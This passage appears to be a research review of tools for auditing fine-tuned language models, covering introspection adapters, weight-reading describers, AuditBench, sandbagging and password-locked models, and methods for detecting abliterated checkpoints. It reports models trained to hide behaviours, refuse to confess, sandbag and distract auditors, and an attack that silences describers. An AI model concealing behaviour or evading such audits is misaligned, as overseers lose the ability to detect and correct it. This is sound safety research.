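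An earlier version shows why this control matters. ceselder, in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, reports that the first reader trained on adapters of varying rank did equally well with the right and the wrong directions, so it had learned nothing from the weights. It named none of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 fine-tunes. After a change in how the training adapters' strength scaled with their rank, it named 48.2 per cent of them.

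That figure counts a fine-tune as a success if any one of the reader's six answers was correct. Only 13.1 per cent of the individual answers were correct. The benchmark's graders know the right answer, but an auditor would have six reports without knowing which, if any, was correct. ceselder also found that comparing the answers with looser descriptions of the behaviours raised scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

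Training on more adapters helped modestly. According to *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of correct answers from 10.5 to 16.8 per cent on 27 unfamiliar fine-tunes, but only from 12.4 to 13.6 per cent on average over four test sets. *LoRAcles* reports smooth improvement up to 100,000 adapters, but notes that the method may need refinement to go further.

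*LoRAcles* also describes its readers as the first tool with non-trivial success at naming semantic triggers, which are defined by meaning, such as a request to fix spelling. The best published figures come from a reader trained further by reinforcement learning, with another model grading its answers. ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, reports that this reader named the trigger at least once in four attempts for 60 per cent of 20 backdoored fine-tunes, and in 30 per cent of all attempts.

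These figures are uncertain because there were so few backdoors, and they are probably too high because ceselder chose this version of the reader partly for its score on the same test. After a little more training, the success rate dropped from 60 to 35 per cent, which is still far better than Goel and colleagues' zero. The type of trigger may explain much of the difference. Unlike a random three-digit code, fixing spelling is an idea that a base model already represents, so an update that responds to it may point in a recognisable direction.

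### Self-description and outside reading compared

An introspection adapter has access to the whole weight difference without taking it as input, because the fine-tuned model already computes with it. So nobody has to choose which directions to keep, and the method applies to full fine-tunes as well as adapters. It also needs far fewer training examples, probably because the model doesn't have to learn a new kind of input.

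But the fine-tune's weights also help produce the report about them. Goel and colleagues point out that the describer may interfere with the changes it is supposed to describe, and that the combined model has no access to the base model for comparison. In principle, a fine-tune that damages the model's ability to answer questions will also make the report worse.

An outside reader avoids this because it takes the suspect weights only as input, and the same model always answers. It also keeps the security advantage of never running the suspect model. However, it can report only what the compression preserves. *LoRAcles* reports some success with full fine-tunes, but a reader first has to approximate each full weight difference by its strongest directions.

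### Language models with no special training

If general-purpose models could reliably read weights as plain text, an auditor would not need a describer for each base model. In November 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* tested whether one could, using adapters for a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the base model and two adapters, one harmless and one backdoored, and had to identify the backdoored one without running any code.

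Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. Guessing would give 16 at either setting. It did not identify the trigger or the hidden behaviour in any of the 64 attempts. The backdoors were not especially subtle, since one inserted malicious links and the other made the model refuse to help.

Astra did better when the malicious adapter always misbehaved, by lying or running a scam. It picked out that adapter in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do that well only about 1 per cent of the time. But the test used two malicious and two harmless adapters, so Astra may have relied on some peculiarity of those four. Its answers mostly cited the fact that the harmless adapters were largest in the later attention layers, which has no obvious connection with lying.

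Astra's best result also came from an indirect clue. In all 10 attempts, it identified a language model that had been poisoned throughout training, because a few special tokens that are rare in ordinary text had trained values in that model and untrained values in the clean one. Astra took those tokens for the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish that the backdoor produces.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar mixture of real reading and guesswork in Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed gave Claude the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, and asked what the networks had learned to recognise. Claude did the local arithmetic well. For two networks, for instance, it worked out that training had stopped after about three steps, and the true number was exactly three.

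Claude was much worse at saying what the numbers meant. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of pictures of vehicles and animals, but it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on fast food. It also described a network that classified satellite images with over 99 per cent accuracy as one trained on animal photos. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the dataset's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Most of these results come from single runs.

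Tools may help AI agents audit weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* mentions two November 2026 blog posts by Fatih Bulut, *Sparks of weight-space auditing*, which report that AI agents can do comparable auditing tasks. It notes that those tests used either much smaller networks or agents that could run Python. An agent with Python can compute singular values and the other statistics that detectors use, so its success would not show that it can read raw weights. That distinction might not matter to an auditor.

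Claude and Astra each used Python to analyse the weights of a small game-playing network and, without running it, translated it into a program that made the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. However, Astra had written that network itself from explicit rules, using only a few of the available weights, whereas ordinary training spreads what a model learns over nearly all of them.

### Invented reports

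Describers make serious mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Shenoy and colleagues found that introspection adapters tend to report behaviours from their own training set, especially on the unmodified base model.

Often the describer identifies the general kind of behaviour but invents the details. Shenoy and colleagues tested one on two sandbagging models that the UK AI Security Institute had built for an auditing exercise. Some form of sandbagging appeared in 33.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for other models with bad behaviours. But a typical answer was that the model would get current-affairs questions wrong unless the user gave a password. The sandbagging models in the describer's training set worked that way, and these two did not. The higher rate is also weak evidence that the describer had detected sandbagging, because the researchers had no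 harmless models of the same kind for comparison and the two models may have resembled the training set in some unrelated respect.

The mix of training examples also affects what a describer reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added the benign roleplay family to the training set, the average verbalization rate for one group of harmful behaviours fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the describer less inclined to report harm. One describer can therefore report harm in a fine-tune that another describes as harmless, depending on how common harmful behaviour was in their training.

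*LoRAcles* warns that outside readers are also prone to hallucinations, and the Qwen3-Coder version often gets the event right but the name wrong. Its documentation advises users to treat its answers as summaries of topics, not facts. Detail is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. Some of these readers' training questions call for extremely detailed answers, so a reader will supply names and figures whether or not it can recover them from the weights.

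### Missing all but the largest change

*LoRAcles* acknowledges that its describers currently report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. Most fine-tunes used to train and test describers have one main behaviour, but a real fine-tune for drafting legal letters might change a model's vocabulary, tone, formatting and knowledge at once. If a describer reported only that the model had learned to write legal letters, it would be correct, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model had a backdoor.

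Introspection adapters have a related weakness because they are trained mostly to report one behaviour per model. One test model had 52 related behaviours and had learned to hide its overall aim. In answer to 100 questions, an adapter identified 16 of the behaviours but never the aim.

The number of directions an outside reader receives may also affect whether its reports are correct. In ceselder's tests, the share of AuditBench fine-tunes with at least one correct report rose from 8.9 per cent with one direction per matrix to 35.7 per cent with 16 or 32, and 42.9 per cent with 48. It fell to 32.1 per cent with 64, twice the largest number used in training. A reader that keeps only the strongest few directions may miss a small change that lies among the weaker ones.

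### One base model at a time

A describer works only for fine-tunes of the base model it was trained with. The directions in an outside reader's prompt have meaning only in that model's residual stream, and an introspection adapter is a correction to that model's weights. Each new base model therefore needs a new collection of fine-tunes and a new describer. Shenoy and colleagues list this initial work as a limitation, though a finished describer takes little compute to use on many fine-tunes. The collections are also small enough to memorise, as Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé found with 520 fine-tunes in *WaXup* (2026).

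Behaviour that was already in the base model is harder for a describer to report, because every training example has it and none of the correct answers mentions it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by planting two behaviours, either in the base model before a describer was trained or after its training. Verbalization rates were 22 and 26 per cent when the behaviours were planted after training, but only 8 and 10 per cent when they were planted before.

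## Can a fine-tune be made to mislead a describer?

Suppose a clinic's patient-intake model steers patients with certain symptoms towards one company's drugs. A describer could mislead the clinic about this in three ways. It could miss the behaviour and describe an ordinary helpful assistant. It could say "I sometimes give one-sided health advice", which is true but leaves out the symptoms and the company. Or it could confidently report something false, such as that the model slips French phrases into its answers.

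If the describer reports nothing, the auditor is no worse off, as long as they don't take that as proof that the model is safe. A partial report can help them look for the right behaviour, but their first test may not show it because they don't know when it appears. A false report wastes the time they spend checking it, and they may stop looking if they believe it describes the model's only oddity.

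All of these failures occur without any attack on the describer. Researchers have also deliberately caused describers to fail to report a behaviour, and one team planted harmless behaviours to distract auditors from a model's real one. But there seems to be no published test of a fine-tune built to make a describer report a false behaviour chosen by the attacker.

### Models trained not to confess

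For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

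Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models often confessed at this stage, meaning they stated their behaviour when asked a general question. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of prompts, compared with about 9 per cent for those trained on conversations.

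The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning, used conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, confession rates were about 1 per cent for models that had learned from conversations and 2 per cent for those that had learned from documents.

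This training was aimed at people who question a model in a chat. It did not account for introspection adapters, which Shenoy and colleagues published about two months later. AuditBench therefore tests whether a describer can overcome a model's training against confessing, but not whether it can withstand an attacker who knows about describers.

In the benchmark's standard audit, an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the suspect model and may have one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 audits.

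With no extra tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. Shenoy and colleagues report that it succeeded in 59 per cent with an introspection adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool in their comparison. The adapter's lead may have nearly disappeared, because the revised version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0 per cent for its best tool. That tool, which doesn't examine the weights, has the suspect model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, from a wide variety of openings written by a second model.

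The text tool's average score comes mostly from the models that had learned from documents. On those, it succeeded in 87 per cent of audits after the milder training and 83 per cent after the stronger. Its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on the other half, which had learned from conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will probably repeat some of that material when it continues a text, but a real attacker does not need to train on such documents. On the models that had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

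Outside readers, which take the weights as input, may now do better than either tool. *LoRAcles* describes its readers as state of the art on AuditBench.

### Why single answers do much worse

The 59 per cent is the success rate of a whole investigation. An adapter's individual answers are right much less often. Boëlle and colleagues trained introspection adapters for a second set of 56 AuditBench models, which have the same behaviours but are built on Qwen3-14B, and asked each model 50 questions. The improvements they report for a new training method imply roughly these verbalization rates for ordinary training:

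| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Milder | 18% |
| Conversations | Stronger | 17% |
| Documents | Milder | 19% |
| Documents | Stronger | 8% |

The overall rate was about 15 per cent, and the new method added 4.7 percentage points. In the last row, the ordinary adapter did barely better than no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models differ too much from the adapter's training examples.

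Most of the gap between the two figures comes from how they are scored. The verbalization rate counts every wrong answer against the adapter, while the agent can ask many questions, follow up a promising answer by chatting with the model, and make ten guesses, only one of which has to be right. The adapters in this test also had a smaller base model than the one behind the 59 per cent figure, and model size affects how well describers work.

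If 15 per cent of answers were correct and the answers were independent, ten answers would include at least one correct one 80 per cent of the time. But the answers aren't independent, because an adapter describes some fine-tunes well and never describes others well. Shenoy and colleagues got at least one correct answer for 50 of the 56 models, or 89 per cent.

The agent still has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones, which may be why it succeeded in only 59 per cent of audits. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents had similar trouble with other tools. They sometimes barely used a helpful tool, and sometimes misread its output. One tool's summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour.

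### True reports that leave out the danger

When the adapters succeeded on harder targets, their reports were mostly partial. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and answer in the same cipher, but behave normally in plain text. This attack targets a provider's fine-tuning service with training data that looks harmless or is unreadable.

The researchers collected 100 answers from the adapter for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grouped similar answers in batches of ten, looked for themes that recurred across batches, and listed the five most likely behaviours in order. The researchers ran this summary step five times per model and counted a run as a success if any of its five guesses was right.

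Overall, 26 of the 45 runs (57.8 per cent) succeeded, and seven of the nine models were identified at least once. Only 7 to 28 per cent of the individual answers were correct, depending on the model, so combining them into a summary helped a great deal. A correct answer that keeps recurring stands out in the summary when the errors are scattered over many topics.

Some errors also recur. In a summary that Shenoy and colleagues present as a success, the top guess is that the model plays down medical emergencies, which they describe as a false claim the adapter often produces. The correct guess, that the model goes along with requests without questioning them, comes second. They don't report using the same procedure on harmless fine-tunes, so nobody knows how often "goes along with requests" would appear among five guesses about a harmless model.

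The adapter never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which the models never learned to write. But the omission could mislead an auditor who checked the adapter's report by sending harmful requests in plain English. The model would refuse them as usual, and the auditor might dismiss a true report as another invention.

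In the model with 52 habits and a concealed overall goal, the habits all served to win high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the goal. One of the 16 had not been trained into the model directly, so the adapter can reveal behaviour that a model has generalised to by itself.

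In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave the original version of the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training, and three of them found that goal by other means. Between them they used attacks on the model's behaviour, analysis of its training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features people can interpret. An auditor of a downloaded fine-tune seldom has the training data, but a list of 16 odd habits is a good start if the auditor asks what the habits have in common.

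The two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute are the hardest case. In the original study, none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. Sandbagging came up in 33.0 per cent of the adapter's answers about these models and in 15.8 per cent of its answers about other misbehaving models, so a single answer that mentions it is weak evidence.

One of the two models, Oak, also has harmless behaviours that its makers added to confuse detection. The adapter often reported these distractors alongside the sandbagging or instead of it, especially when asked general questions about quirks. It did so less often when asked about problematic behaviour. The other model, Cedar, has no distractors, and the adapter reported none.

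Oak comes closest to a deliberate attempt to steer what a describer reports, although its makers were trying to confuse auditors in general. The adapter's reports about Oak's distractors were true, so an auditor who checked them might trust the adapter more, even though it had led them away from the behaviour that mattered.

### Confident false reports

Outright false reports are common even when nobody tries to cause them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the published introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B on eight fine-tunes, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. They asked each fine-tune 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted the questions with at least one correct answer.

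The adapter scored 100 per cent on questions about two fine-tunes, one that formats answers as a computer terminal session and one that weaves French phrases into its replies when the prompt contains some French. It scored zero on a fine-tune that switches entirely to French after a special token, and almost zero on one that turns word-counting tasks into polite requests for cooperation.

On the two fine-tunes where the adapter found almost nothing, at least 99 per cent of its answers confidently named a wrong behaviour. Across all eight fine-tunes, the share was 59 per cent. An auditor would find it hard to tell when this adapter has failed, because its wrong answers look much like its correct ones.

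The way Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapters probably encourages this. In the preference stage, a bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" scored 3 or 4 out of 10, while an invention scored 1 or 2. But the preferred answer in each pair had to score at least 7, so a bland answer could appear only as the worse one, and the adapter never learned that saying little is better than making something up. Some of the training fine-tunes didn't show their planted behaviour when the researchers tested them, but the adapter learned to report it anyway. Leaving out the clearest such cases made little difference to its accuracy, though.

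The eighth fine-tune, trained only on ordinary instructions and answers, shows the effect on a harmless model. Its one real change was a tendency to give more thorough answers. It mentioned this for 55 per cent of the questions without the adapter and 36 per cent with it, and most of the wrong answers it gave with the adapter were invented quirks.

Even the two perfect scores may overstate how well the adapter works. Kutsyk and Zieliński inferred that both fine-tunes were probably among its training examples, if Shenoy and colleagues used the default settings of their published code. When Kutsyk and Zieliński planted the same French-phrase behaviour with different LoRA settings, the adapter's coverage fell from near-perfect to almost none. Whether the adapter works can therefore depend on settings that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and that a fine-tune's publisher might choose for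 innocent reasons.

Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that a wrong report is worse than no report because it leads the auditor to investigate the wrong thing. AuditBench offers some support for this. One of its tools, honesty steering, adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs to make it more honest. Honesty steering is not a describer, but it produced errors that resemble a describer's false reports. Steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and agents spent time on those false leads. The agents' success rate was 22.3 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent with no tool.

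These errors are accidental, but an attacker would want to control them. If a malicious fine-tune made a describer report a fondness for tidal pools, for example, the auditor would have a harmless explanation for anything else that looked odd. The closest thing to a test of this is a control experiment with *LoRAcle*, an outside reader, which predicted the right answers less well from another fine-tune's weight directions than from random ones. According to its documentation, this is because the reader bases its answers on whatever the directions encode.

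That experiment shows that an outside reader can be led to confidently describe the wrong fine-tune. The directions came from a real fine-tune that had learned something else, and the reader was right to describe that one. Nobody has shown that one set of weights can carry a working harmful behaviour and also produce a chosen false description.

The usual way of grading describers would not reveal such an attack, because marking each answer right or wrong gives the same zero to a bland answer, a random invention and a planned falsehood. A proper test would specify the false behaviour in advance, count how often the describer reports it, and check that the fine-tuned model still shows the harmful behaviour.

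### When the attacker controls the weights

The only failure that researchers have deliberately caused in a describer is silence. In May 2026, Merrill and Medley's *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* showed that someone who controls the released weights can silence an introspection adapter. Detection on seven fine-tunes fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 20 per cent, while the models' behaviour stayed the same.

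Shenoy replied that his team had meant the adapters for providers who run the fine-tuning themselves. Both sides have a point, but each point shows less than it may seem to.

Anyone able to plant a harmful behaviour in a fine-tune can also suppress the introspection adapter's report of it. If a firm downloads a fine-tune from a stranger who might know about the adapter, a report that mentions no harm is therefore hardly any evidence of safety. The attack was tried on only seven fine-tunes, but one working attack is enough to support this conclusion. The adapter's positive reports can still be useful, because an auditor can test a specific claim by running the model. Merrill and Medley expect the problem to affect any tool that relies on a model's internal state, but they tested only the introspection adapter.

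Under this reply, Shenoy and colleagues' results for providers still hold, because a customer who never touches the weights can't carry out this attack. But the adapters then have fewer uses, since a firm that downloads finished weights is one of the more obvious users of such a tool.

This also doesn't show that the adapters are reliable for providers. The best evidence for that setting is the test on the nine cipher models, where the adapter missed two in every run even though nobody had designed the training data to evade it. A customer who can't change the weights directly still chooses the training examples and could choose them to evade the adapter, which neither side has tested.

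## How can a tiny adapter change behaviour so much, and can its weights reveal what it does?

Describers often fail even when nobody has tried to fool them, likely because a weight difference can contain very little of the behaviour it causes. A base model has already learned from its training text how people flatter, threaten, solve equations and write malicious code, and fine-tuning can make it do one of these things habitually without adding much knowledge. Researchers call this elicitation, and a small adapter that does it is an elicitation adapter. Teaching, by contrast, adds an ability the base model lacks.

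### Measuring elicitation in bits

A model with a dormant ability can score just as badly on a test as a model without it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by how much information the training has to supply. They look at how well the model predicts each training answer just before learning from it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p bits, so a surprising answer costs many bits and an expected one costs few. The excess description length (EDL) is then

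EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the trained model averages 0.5 bits on new ones. The EDL is 5 − 2 = 3 bits, nearly all of it from the first example. A model that has to learn a subject from nothing goes on being surprised for far longer, and its total is much higher.

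*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of what the model could do.

### Why size is a poor guide to effect

Let f be a number that measures some behaviour, such as the log-odds that a model complies with a certain request. For a small change ΔW to one weight matrix, the change in f is roughly the gradient times the update:

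Δf ≈ Σ Gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ

The gradient entry Gᵢⱼ is the rate at which f changes as the weight Wᵢⱼ increases. For an update of a given size (its Frobenius norm), the sum of the products GᵢⱼΔWᵢⱼ is largest when ΔW is proportional to G, because every entry then changes f in the same direction, and the sum equals ‖G‖ × ‖ΔW‖. In a random update, the entries' contributions mostly cancel out. With N entries, a typical random update must be √N times larger to have the same effect, which is 4,096 times larger for a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

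If an update along the gradient raises the log-odds that the model complies from −2 to 2, the probability that it complies rises from 12 to 88 per cent. A random update of the same size would typically shift that probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Real fine-tunes are neither random nor perfectly aligned with one gradient, and the approximation becomes inaccurate for large updates, so the ratio between two actual fine-tunes will be less extreme. Even so, a screen based on size can't rule out a harmful change. In Kabra and colleagues' test of toy networks, for example, overall weight size barely distinguished networks with faint backdoors from clean ones.

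The gradient also helps to explain why low rank is so little of a handicap. When a matrix turns an input x into an output y = Wx, the gradient for that one token is

G = gxᵀ, where g = ∂f/∂y

The gradient of a weight matrix for one token is a column times a row, so it has rank 1. Over many tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products, which a single product can approximate well if the inputs share a strong component. In that case, a rank-1 adapter can make nearly the most efficient change possible.

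A low-rank adapter stores few values, but it can still make a change to the weights that is large in norm. One rank-1 adapter discussed below had a scaling factor of 256, which multiplies the update learned in training.

### What 208 bits can hold

The most extreme adapter so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method changes a weight matrix as follows:

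W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U and V contain the two strongest singular directions of the base matrix W, and Σ contains their strengths. Each P is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices in the model share.

With 13 such numbers, a Qwen model with seven billion weights went from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. With 120 it reached 95 per cent. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same space as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to explain how to read a word problem, plan the steps and do the sums, so those skills must come from the base model. The 208 bits select one of about 4 × 10⁶² settings, somewhat as a library shelf mark identifies a book without containing any of it.

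Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training only has to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Some of the gain may be even more superficial. A second table in their paper takes its baseline from another project's evaluation, where the untrained model already scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 91.8 per cent after training 13 numbers. The average over six maths tests is more convincing. Training the 13 numbers raised it from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, which reached 55.2.

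The result depends on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and learns only whether its answer was right. This gives it at most one bit of feedback per attempt. Supervised training on worked answers also makes the model reproduce each answer's incidental wording, which takes up capacity, and 13 numbers trained this way reached only 83 per cent. Researchers usually plant backdoors by supervised training, so a backdoor may need a larger update. The experiments cover only maths, and the smallest updates worked much better on Qwen than on Llama.

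It doesn't seem essential to choose carefully which weights to train. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 per cent takes thousands to tens of thousands of weights, which is still a tiny fraction of a model.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

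These results leave some doubt about whether the ability was there beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed that doubt in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to hide abilities. The models learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers, without the password.

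On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so it must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one supplies so little information (at most two bits for a choice among four options).

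Training on one branch of maths also restored the model's ability in the others, and often abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. The demonstrations apparently led the model to answer well in general.

The locked abilities may have been unusually easy to recover, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of the models specifically to show them with the password. In a toy test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) later tried a new way of hiding abilities. Of the methods they tested on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities.

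### One direction per layer

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is an even simpler change than a rank-1 adapter, because the vector is the same for every input and so can't contain anything about the particular problem the model is solving. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer and left the original weights unchanged. This raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on GSM8K from 66.0 to 87.2 per cent, the same score it reached when they trained every weight. For other combinations of model and test, the vectors scored between 7 percentage points lower and 8 points higher than full training.

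Rank-1 adapters can produce longer reasoning too. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained one on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter's trainable weights amounted to less than 0.03 per cent of the base model's 32 billion. On three benchmarks, it recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

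If such adapters only bring out existing abilities, they should fail on models that lack those abilities. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* supports this. Training on 29 worked solutions clearly improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but the 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions improved little or got worse. The small models may have lacked only the ability to follow DeepSeek's style of reasoning, since Sinii and colleagues improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by rewarding its own correct answers.

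Harmful behaviour can be just as easy to bring out. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues developed a rank-1 version of the experiment in 2025, and Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated it with risky financial advice in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). Their rank-1 adapter, the one with the scaling factor of 256, made a 14-billion-weight model give harmful answers to harmless general questions. A few thousand examples of bad financial advice don't show how to be malicious about other subjects, so that ability must have come from the base model.

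Rao and colleagues also doubt other claims about the phenomenon. At first, training on a small amount of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against further bad training, but the protection disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's direction turns sharply during training when the misbehaviour appears. Rao and colleagues saw this turn in the first round of training but not in later rounds, and concluded that it doesn't reliably track behaviour. An auditor couldn't check a downloaded adapter for the turn anyway, because that requires copies of the adapter from throughout its training.

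### What this means for describers

Introspection adapters appear to be elicitation adapters themselves, since even a version with only one fixed vector makes correct reports much more common. A single vector can't store descriptions of every behaviour a fine-tune might have, so the fine-tune must supply the content of the report.

Shenoy and colleagues traced how this might happen for one behaviour, adding a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into the vocabulary tokens it made most likely. Even without the introspection adapter, words related to the behaviour appeared in the middle layers, but faded before the last layer and never reached the answer. With a rank-1 adapter at layer 20, these words persisted to the last layer. Adapters placed much later worked less well, presumably because too few layers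 remained to act on the change.

A describer that runs inside the fine-tune therefore doesn't have to decode the weight difference, because the base model already does. It is less clear how this works for backdoors. Goel and colleagues' describer named hidden topics without the code that triggers them, so presumably either a topic leaves some trace in the model even without the code, or the describer activates the topic some other way.

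### What an outside reader has to work with

A weight-based detector or explainer is given only the weight difference, so it has to learn how each direction affects the base model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters at one layer and measured what each adapter added to the model at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In nearly every case the additions lay along a single direction, so the adapter acted almost like a fixed vector even though it could have used 64 directions.

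Some of these vectors were readable. For a model trained to make safe choices, the vocabulary tokens closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". For other tasks, such as learning a mathematical function under a codename, the closest tokens made no sense. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors directly for one function and changed only the random seed, the vectors pointed in quite different directions. So a reader can't just memorise one direction per behaviour, which may partly explain why readers need so many training adapters.

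Triggers are even harder to find from an adapter's weights. In another experiment, a single vector, added to the last token of every prompt, made the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, so the base model must have been detecting the trigger. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector makes the last token attend to information that the trigger already carries. To find such a trigger, a reader would have to work out how the vector interacts with the base model's attention. This may be another reason Goel and colleagues' describers never named a trigger.

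*LoRAcle* would probably work poorly on the 13-number adapters, because it receives an update's directions without their strengths. For these adapters, the directions lie in the same two-dimensional spaces whatever the task, since those spaces come from the base model, and only the angles within them can differ.

Running the model makes directions much easier to interpret. Ward and colleagues recorded when each part of their reasoning adapter was active on real text, and found that one part responded to the word "Wait" and another to the numbering of positions in molecules. Only 22 per cent of the parts had a single clear meaning, compared with 62 per cent of the features produced by a sparse autoencoder trained on all the parts together. *Watch the Weights* monitors a model's activity along the strongest singular directions of a weight difference. This method stopped up to 100 per cent of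 the attacks that used a backdoor to bypass safety training, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2 per cent of inputs. It also revealed what some commercial models had been fine-tuned to do, including writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

### When the form of the edit is known

Even a small update can be easy to spot if an auditor knows what form to expect. Many people publish "abliterated" versions of open models, edited so they no longer refuse harmful requests. The usual edit removes the component of the weights that writes along one direction associated with refusal, so the change has rank 1 or close to it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, July 2026) tested an audit based on this fact.

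The audit compares the suspect model with a trusted reference, such as the original release, and combines two signals. One comes from running both models on harmful and harmless prompts, and measures how much of the reference's internal separation between the two kinds the suspect still has. The other is the share of each weight difference that lies in its strongest direction, averaged over matrices in the middle layers:

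E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This score is the reciprocal of the stable rank. An update with singular values (5, 1, 1, 1) scores 25/28, or 0.89, while one with four equal values scores 0.25. Multiplying either update by 0.01 doesn't change its score, so by this measure a small edit is as visible as a large one.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless variants from four model families. The AUROC covers all the models. For the last two columns, the threshold came from the other families.

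| Signal | AUROC | Detected in a new family | False positives in a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal separation | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight difference | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

With a threshold set on all the families together, the combined audit missed only 4 of the 57. But the sample is small, and the true false positive rate in a new family could plausibly be between 3 and 22 per cent.

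The weight signal is high for any low-rank edit, including one that strengthens refusal, but the harmless models in the test included no low-rank edits. By the formula, every rank-1 adapter scores exactly 1 on the matrices it changes, so this signal alone would flag Ward and colleagues' harmless reasoning adapter. The internal separation ties the audit to refusal in particular, and measuring it requires running the model.

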